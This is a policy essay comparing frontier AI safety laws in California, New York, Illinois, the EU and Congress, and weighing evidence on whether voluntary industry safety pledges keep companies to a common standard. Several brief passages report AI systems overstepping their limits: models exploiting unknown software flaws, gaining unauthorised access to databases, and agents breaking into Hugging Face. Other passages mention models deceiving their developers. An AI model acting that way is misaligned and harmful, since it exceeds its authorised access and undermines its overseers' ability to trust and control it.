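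The legislature also left out the strongest part of the Seoul pledge. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and to review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it sets no level of risk at which the company must stop. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, California can enforce that promise until the company removes it.

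### The first year of SB 53

Singer and colleagues published their assessment on 10 November 2026, about a year after Newsom signed the law. They found that the dangers had become more concrete in that time. Models had discovered and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. People had previously discussed both as hypothetical risks.

They consider SB 53 "a critical first step" and credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But they also want California to build its capacity for testing and assessment, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that might fully automate AI research. The state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover.

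It is unclear which companies SB 53 covers now. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets the law's computing threshold, but also that the law covers about five to eight companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the research group Epoch AI counted three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If that count is right, the law might not cover Anthropic, which endorsed it. The true number may well be higher, because the count predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a developer used.

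This is a problem for a common floor because a company could build a dangerous model with less computing power. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could create "a false sense of security". SB 53 has the same weakness. Lehane's proposal to base rules on what a model can do would avoid this problem, though someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rules applied.

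The reporting rules leave another gap. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in like that, with nobody hurt, might not require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer in that way.

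The reports are confidential too. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year, which should give the public its first official count of incidents. The same year, the state's Department of Technology will start recommending updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It can only advise the legislature, because legislators removed an earlier provision letting the Attorney General write rules on them (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*).

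### Europe's code of practice

The European Union began with a binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models for the same duties.

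The Act describes developers' duties only broadly, so in 2025 experts, companies and other groups worked out a code of practice that explains them in more detail. A developer can sign the code and use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance in some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and a number of smaller companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. CSIS reports that others in the industry made the same complaint.

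All the code's signatories work from the same text, while each Californian developer writes its own. The code also covers dangers that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. It requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it can't find suitable experts. A company in a hurry might use either exception to avoid a delay.

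Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

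### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. The version that followed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in December was much closer to California's SB 53. It dropped whistleblower protections and a requirement for outside evaluation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office, and requires faster incident reports than California does.

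Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, it requires large developers to have their safety practices independently audited every year. According to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026), no other American jurisdiction required this at the time. Dunne thinks the three states planned their laws as a set. He also expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, because separate systems for each state would be inconvenient. If he is right, the Illinois law could raise the standard for customers in Texas too.

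The table shows how the measures differ on outside assessment and incident reports. The reporting deadline in the last row comes from the June 2026 draft that the bill developed from.

| Measure | Status | Outside assessment | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but companies must disclose its extent | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
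| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Optional, with disclosure | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law since July 2026; audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Required by the code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Congress, FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced July 2026 | Independent audits | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger |

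### Congress and the states

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

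The draft would also have made CAISI permanent and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its current budget. CAISI, which now depends on companies' consent, would have licensed the auditors in a mandatory system.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Crowell & Moring note that it includes many of the Accord's principles, so Congress could make much of the Accord compulsory by passing the bill.

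By mid-September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined package in December. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist considered the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted that Congress would pass it without weakening it. One safety group had already said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

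The hardest political question is pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

Congress had already rejected broader attempts to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal money from states with AI laws his administration considered onerous. Dunne says Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed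 or withdrew measures as a result, but California, New York and Illinois did not. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*).

By November, Congress had not overridden any of the three states' frontier laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, argues that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that states have been a backstop while Congress stalled, and that restricting their power to act would be "a generational mistake". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports both arguments.

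Pre-emption could strengthen or weaken safety requirements, depending on what replaces the state laws. Audits every six months would be stricter than anything the three states require. But if Congress passed the freeze without the audits, developers would lose their existing duties without taking on new ones. Even under the full draft, the federal audit and transparency rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

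### Do companies end up writing their own rules?

Critics say that this approach lets companies write the rules that later bind them. They can point to SB 53, which legislators weakened after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Legislators cut the penalty, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of models used inside companies confidential. They also added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote.

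The pattern extends beyond California. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". No newer state bill in its comparison kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

Defenders can reply that companies didn't draft SB 53. Another California Legislature analysis lists its sponsors as three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and OpenAI was among the companies that raised concerns about it. Companies still influenced the law by establishing the practices it copied and opposing the parts that went further.

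People who study these laws also move between governments and companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined the California office that receives the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* discloses all this. Few people understand frontier AI regulation, and the companies can hire them, though this doesn't make the report's argument wrong.

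SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the objection that large companies want rules to burden smaller rivals isn't convincing in its case.

A harder problem is that punishing companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing the framework that includes the biologists' test might suggest changing "will test" to "may test where appropriate". This would lower the risk of action by the Attorney General but leave the public less safe. Europe's code reduces this problem because a signatory can't rewrite the common text on its own.

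Critics also expect a law based on existing practice to freeze standards at a level companies already find easy to meet. CSIS itself calls the most widely accepted measures "the minimum common denominator". Even an easy minimum is useful if some companies would otherwise fall below it, though much depends on whether legislators can raise it later.

Some advocates of lighter regulation think SB 53 avoids freezing current safety practices in place because companies can update their own frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* both favor compulsory disclosure over detailed rules. But the same flexibility also lets companies weaken their frameworks.

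The recent history of audit rules is the best evidence against a permanent freeze. California dropped outside evaluation from SB 53 in September 2025. Ten months later Illinois made audits compulsory, and in September 2026 Newsom signed laws creating a scheme for approving auditors. OpenAI supported those laws and said it had reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

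Legislators can add to a modest law fairly soon after passing it. But much of the recent push for stricter rules came from alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, as well as from patient study of companies' reports. The Illinois audit requirement also doesn't begin until 2028, and by then developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

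## The case that voluntary commitments cannot set a floor

Some critics think voluntary commitments will never produce a minimum standard, however much companies improve the wording. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris Call, but he said that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

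CeSIA, the French group that criticized the Paris Call for lacking enforcement, doesn't think national laws are enough either. In September 2025 it publicized a "Global Call" for limits on AI, which argued that only an international agreement could ensure that companies develop AI safely (CeSIA, 2025).

Sceptics make four arguments. Careless companies can avoid the commitments, and any company can rewrite its own. A pledge may also weaken pressure for a law, or persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The last two arguments are more serious because they imply that a pledge could leave the public worse off than no pledge.

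### Careless companies can stay out, or sign and do little

A demanding pledge requires the most change from a company that takes few precautions, so the companies that most need to improve have the most reason not to sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the Paris Call can be without the United States and China.

A careless company may also have a good reason to sign. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that economists expect in such schemes. Poor performers may join to hide their records (adverse selection). Members may skip the work after joining because nobody checks (moral hazard). And companies may enjoy the industry's better reputation while others do the work that earns it (free riding).

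Researchers were able to look for these problems in the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. By 1990, 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980. In October 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care.

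Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste continually, for example, but not by any set amount. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, though one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 it had never expelled a company for this.

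King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) is a study of whether the programme made its members cleaner. It covers 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. The authors measured pollution in these steps:

1. They took each facility's yearly releases of 246 toxic chemicals, which American law required it to report.
2. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
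3. They worked out how much pollution to expect from a facility of that size, in that part of the industry, in that year.
4. They compared the real figure with the expected one, and tracked how the difference changed from year to year.

This meant that a large pesticide factory looked bad only if it polluted more than similar factories, not just because it was large or made pesticides.

The companies that had joined by 1990 were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, which measures how much companies' yearly results usually vary.

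King and Lenox were cautious about this gap. It stopped being statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that test depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership changed fairly little, from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. So the study gives only weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, but better evidence that it didn't speed improvement up.

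The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members kept improving at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to the companies outside it, in which case signing would have partly protected members from scrutiny.

The study has other limits. It measured toxic releases but not worker safety or emergency planning, where members may have done better. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison. Economists studying other voluntary pollution programmes in the United States have found mixed results.

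Responsible Care therefore supports only part of the sceptics' argument. Heavily polluting companies didn't stay away, and King and Lenox found no sign that they rushed to join later. But joining changed little. The programme's coverage was also poor, because fewer than one in ten of the industry's companies were members, although those members made most of its output.

The industry later changed the programme. An industry representative told Duke's student newspaper that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get certificates from independent assessors.

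Even compulsory certification may not have achieved much. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no statistically significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect. But the result should worry anyone who expects the Accord's auditors to make AI safer just by checking that companies' controls work as designed.

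### Companies can rewrite their own promises

A company that makes a voluntary promise can usually change it. Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, and some observers thought the new version was weaker. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that no outside body could object, demand reasons or impose a penalty. Anthropic rewrote the framework again in 2026 and removed a promise to pause.

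Rost's main criticism is that companies themselves define what safety means, test whether they have met the definition and interpret the results. Suppose a company decides that a model is safe if it gives beginners "little" help with making a pathogen. Its staff write 100 questions, the model answers 40 correctly, and managers decide that 40 counts as little help. Everyone involved might be honest, but an outsider who thinks the limit should be 10 cannot overrule them.

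Rost calls this "self-referential opacity" and argues that disclosure can't fix it. A law can make a company publish a fact it has hidden. But if the company in the example published all 100 questions and the score, the company itself would still decide whether 40 was acceptable.

The paper compares six ways of governing AI, using six tests from political theory. The table gives Rost's ratings for three of them. The voluntary commitments he examined include the White House and Seoul commitments and three companies' safety frameworks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI.

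| Test | Voluntary commitments | UK AISI | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: decisions have public reasons that people could reasonably accept | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: someone independent can demand answers and impose penalties | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Corrigibility: someone can correct or stop the system | Strained | Failing | Strong |
| Non-domination: people affected can challenge decisions | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
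| Subsidiarity: the right level of government or organisation decides | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: the arrangement survives when one part fails | Failing | Strained | Strained |

Voluntary commitments fail four of the six tests, the worst result in the paper. They do better than UK AISI on corrigibility because a company can stop its own model, while the institute has no power to stop any model.

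These ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges. He also can't tell whether voluntary commitments score badly because they are voluntary or because the models they cover are so capable. Some of the tests matter more than others for a common floor. A pledge that executives negotiated in private might fail on legitimacy and still make every company test for biological weapons. Accountability matters more than legitimacy, because without it a company can fall below the floor and face no consequences.

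Rost's paper appeared in April 2026, before companies agreed to external auditors in the Accord. An auditor could catch a company that skipped its own test, which would partly answer the criticism, but managers could still decide that 40 correct answers was acceptable.

A medical device manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance which changes it may make to a device, and any other change needs a new review. Rost suggests that AI safety frameworks could work similarly. For example, a company could add tests whenever it liked but would need a regulator's review before raising its danger threshold. Current frameworks have no such outside check.

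An industry that can rewrite its own promises can make them stricter, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. But it did so after years of poor results and public criticism, and it could have chosen not to.

### A pledge can take the place of a law

The most developed version of this argument comes from economics. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model voluntary action as a way for companies to keep the public out of politics. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so if companies voluntarily give people enough of what they want, it is no longer worth campaigning for the rest.

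Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public and that a campaign certain to win it would cost $30 million. The public would campaign, because it would gain $70 million overall. But if companies first took voluntary precautions worth $70 million to the public, the law would add only $30 million, which is what the campaign would cost. If the precautions were worth even slightly more, the public would have no reason to campaign.

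The public gains about $70 million either way, and voluntary action spares everyone the expense of a political fight. The companies also gain, because they avoid the last and probably most expensive precautions. Voluntary action can therefore prevent a law and still leave everyone at least as well off as they would have been after a campaign.

The outcome is much worse for the public if campaigning is harder. If the campaign would cost $90 million because the people at risk are scattered and badly organised, companies can prevent it by offering only $10 million of precautions. The public still does no worse than it would by campaigning. But if legislators would have passed the law without a campaign, the public loses $90 million of protection. If a campaign would cost more than $100 million, companies don't need to offer anything.

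The public can also misjudge the value of the companies' precautions. Suppose the campaign again costs $30 million, and the precautions seem to be worth $70 million but are really worth $20 million. The law would have added another $80 million, so the public loses $50 million by calling off the campaign. Vague promises are therefore a problem even when nobody breaks them. Companies could also drop their precautions once the campaign is called off, and the public would have to pay for a second one.

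The example also treats the industry as one company. A law would cover every developer, including those that take no voluntary precautions. A pledge by six careful companies might satisfy the public and so prevent a law whose main benefit would have been to control a seventh company that made no pledge.

Maxwell and colleagues also studied real companies, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their toxic releases when that threat grew. This is good evidence that political pressure produces voluntary action, and that the action can be more than public relations. It is weaker evidence that the cuts prevented any particular law.

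AI companies' pledges haven't ended demands for compulsory rules. On 21 September 2026, more than three years after the first White House commitments, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before release, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new institution to set standards and verify compliance. Several American states have passed AI laws since the pledges.

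But later events give the sceptics some support. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched that appeal, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, endorsed it. Seven weeks later all three countries signed the Paris Call, which makes no testing compulsory. They may see the Paris Call as a first step, or they may have accepted what the companies were willing to offer.

Governments can have a financial reason to prefer a pledge to a law. Global News reports that Carney had recently announced a $1.6 billion federal investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed in Paris. A strict law might reduce the value of that investment, while a declaration probably won't.

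### Reassurance can lead people to accept more risk

A pledge can also change what customers and the public do to protect themselves. Suppose a hospital would accept an AI system that makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 cases. It can't measure the rate itself, but it sees that the supplier has signed a declaration with heads of government, so it buys the system and lets it work without a doctor checking each answer. If the real rate is one in 10,000, the hospital has accepted ten times the risk it intended to. If the supplier had promised nothing, the hospital might have had a doctor check the answers.

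King and Lenox describe two ways this can happen. One is that an industry programme can act as a "smoke screen". Without a programme, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once they all join, it is harder to tell the careful companies from the rest. A member can also cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

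The other comes from what the industry was trying to protect. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch need the limit to work, or they will run out of fish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, so its trade association can help it by improving public opinion, even if the pollution stays the same. AI companies are somewhere between the two. A model that breaks into its own developer's systems is a problem for that developer whatever the public thinks, but much of the harm from a model would fall on other people.

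King and Lenox could compare members of the chemical industry's voluntary program with other companies only because the law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases. AI has no comparable public record of how often each company's models behave dangerously, so it would be much harder to find out whether signatories are safer than other companies.

This is still the least well supported of the four arguments. The chemical study measured pollution, not what the plants' neighbours believed, so it can't show that anybody took a risk because of Responsible Care. The effect also depends on people trusting the pledges, and a hospital that had read the Accord closely might trust its supplier less.

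### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that some good practices spread without a law. Many AI companies published safety frameworks before California required them to. Even Rost accepts that the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required, and that several have delayed or restricted releases after their own tests.

Sceptics can answer that companies adopt the practices that save or make them money. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions this as one possible explanation for voluntary environmental work, since a factory that wastes less material also saves money. An AI company similarly has its own reasons to stop thieves copying its model weights. It has much less reason to delay a profitable model because of a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. So the spread of cheap or profitable practices is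 weak evidence that expensive ones will spread too.

Another reply is that the realistic alternative to a pledge may be no rule at all. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help if they meet environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these as a cheap and superior substitute for regulation. Lyon argues that the agreements may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger.

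If Congress wasn't about to pass a law in 2026, the Accord hasn't displaced one. This is a good answer to the claim that pledges do harm, but it doesn't show that they set a floor, because the best available agreement can still be weak.

Defenders can also point out that programmes improve. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, still requires its members to take part in the programme. Its *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* adds that members must have outside audits, and that they began reporting more figures on their air emissions in 2024.

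King thinks self-regulation can work, and that the effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, have impartial checks on whether members comply, and have a way to agree new rules as circumstances change. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Voluntary programmes could still help under either explanation, but neither gives a reason to think that a promise does much without outside pressure.

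### What to expect if the sceptics are right

The sceptics should expect the least careful developers to stay outside the agreements, or to sign them and carry on much as before. Companies that signed the Accord or the Paris Call would then be no safer, on any measure outsiders could check, than similar companies that didn't. Signatories would also loosen their promises without asking anyone when keeping them became expensive.

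If the sceptics are right, governments that have obtained pledges will pass weaker laws, or pass them later, than governments that haven't. This will be hard to test, because countries that prefer pledges may have been less likely to legislate anyway. The sceptics' case would be weaker if legislators kept turning the pledges into binding rules, especially rules that covered companies that had refused to sign.

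Sceptics also expect improvement to depend on outside pressure. They would be wrong on this important point if Congress gave up on regulation and companies still made their commitments stricter, even though doing so really hurt them.

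## Whether companies keep their promises

The fullest study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers the oldest set, the White House commitments of 2023. Wang and colleagues checked what the sixteen companies that made these commitments had done to meet them by the end of 2024. OpenAI had publicly shown that it did 83 per cent of what it promised, and Apple 13 per cent. The average across the sixteen was about 53 per cent.

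### Turning a pledge into a score

Each of the study's thirty yes-or-no questions is based on an excerpt from the commitments. The promise to secure model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it for their jobs.

Some questions needed further rules. To pass on "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to say it had one and show in its documents that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed.

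The scoring went like this:

1. The researchers collected what each company had published about its own models and policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
2. They ran an automated web search for each company and each question, and read the pages it found.
3. Two of them separately answered all 480 questions (thirty for each of sixteen companies), giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

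Anthropic ranked next after OpenAI with 80 per cent, followed by Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Those four, along with Amazon and Meta, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work. The six members averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41.

Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two out of three. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text but full marks in a table.)

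### Why the average is misleading

The sixteen companies scored an average of 53 per cent on thirty questions about whether they kept their promises. Only two of the questions were passed by all sixteen, and those are the only two points on which the industry has a common minimum standard.

One criterion was whether the companies reported what their models could do, which a company selling a model would want to do anyway. The other was whether they had joined a forum for sharing safety information. They all met it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues weren't sure that its members shared any information about risks with each other.

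Without Apple, which had signed only five months before the study's cut-off date, the number of questions that every company passed rises from two to six. But three of the extra four are about labelling AI-generated images and sound, and half the companies passed those automatically because they made no models that produced either.

The overall score also counts every question equally. A company could do nothing to protect its model weights and still score 90 per cent, because only three of the thirty questions are about that.

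It might be fairer to look only at companies near the frontier, because it matters much less whether Adobe tests its models for biological weapons risks. The lowest scores among the Frontier Model Forum's members were 67 per cent, for Amazon and Meta, which is much higher than the lowest score overall, though Meta scored zero on model weights. The study leaves out xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek because they never made these commitments.

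### What the study can't show

A company scored zero on a question if the researchers found no public evidence that it had done what it promised. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept those promises and still scored badly. This matters most for security, because a company that described its defences in detail might help a thief. The 17 per cent doesn't mean that most companies left their models unguarded. But for each of the three security questions, at least one company had found something it could safely disclose.

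The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a useful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it had partnered with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Some companies claimed credit that the researchers didn't give them. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what a company told the public. Salesforce pointed to the bounties it pays for finding security flaws, but hadn't said that those bounties covered its AI systems. Both companies could argue that the White House text didn't rule out their reading, so the problem is as much with the text as with the companies.

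The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for, although those companies may instead have tried harder. To measure the effect of signing, the researchers would have needed scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that didn't sign.

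### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were due by February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

By December 2025, twenty companies had signed and twelve of them had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

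Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework by the middle of 2026. Mistral may have written one, because it signed Europe's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. But Mistral promised at Seoul to publish its framework, so giving it only to the Office would not keep that promise.

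So 60 per cent of the signatories did the simplest part of what they promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements and shows that their content varies a lot. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some way of holding the company to its policy. Only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only seven describe how the company will make sure its tests reveal everything a model can do.

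The Seoul signatories had also promised to hold back any model they couldn't make safe enough. METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine frameworks and for stopping development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By July 2026 four of these companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, which didn't assess G42 or Microsoft.

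METR's comparison shows what companies wrote down, but the wording can be very weak. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, though xAI wrote only that it "may utilize" them. The frameworks also don't all cover the same dangers. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. The exception is Cohere's, which deals with risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination.

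### How good the frameworks are

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risks, has tried to measure the quality of the same twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 per cent for a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent for addressing it moderately well and 100 per cent for meeting the highest standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

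Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. Most companies had no process for finding new kinds of danger. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve said nothing about internal audits.

These scores are very low partly because the standard is so high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and other industries took decades to develop the practices they used as a model. They therefore also calculated that a company matching its best competitor on each criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. This helps answer companies that say stronger promises are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them.

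Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, because the company thinks the research on how likely they are is immature. That is a fair criticism of the research, but a company that waits for better evidence may release a dangerous model in the meantime, which the Seoul commitments were meant to prevent.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

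A high score also doesn't mean that a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, and checked whether a process existed, not whether it was any good. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it had set that threshold far too high.

Companies also change their frameworks faster than researchers can compare them. METR and SaferAI both used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by November 2026. The company had issued five versions that year.

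### Grades for what companies do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, examines companies' practices as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

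Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had graded eight of the same companies in December 2025, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. Anthropic's score, among the highest, hardly changed between the two editions, from 2.67 to 2.66. The lowest score among the eight fell by about half, from 0.98 to 0.47, and Mistral, which was new to the later edition, scored 0.33.

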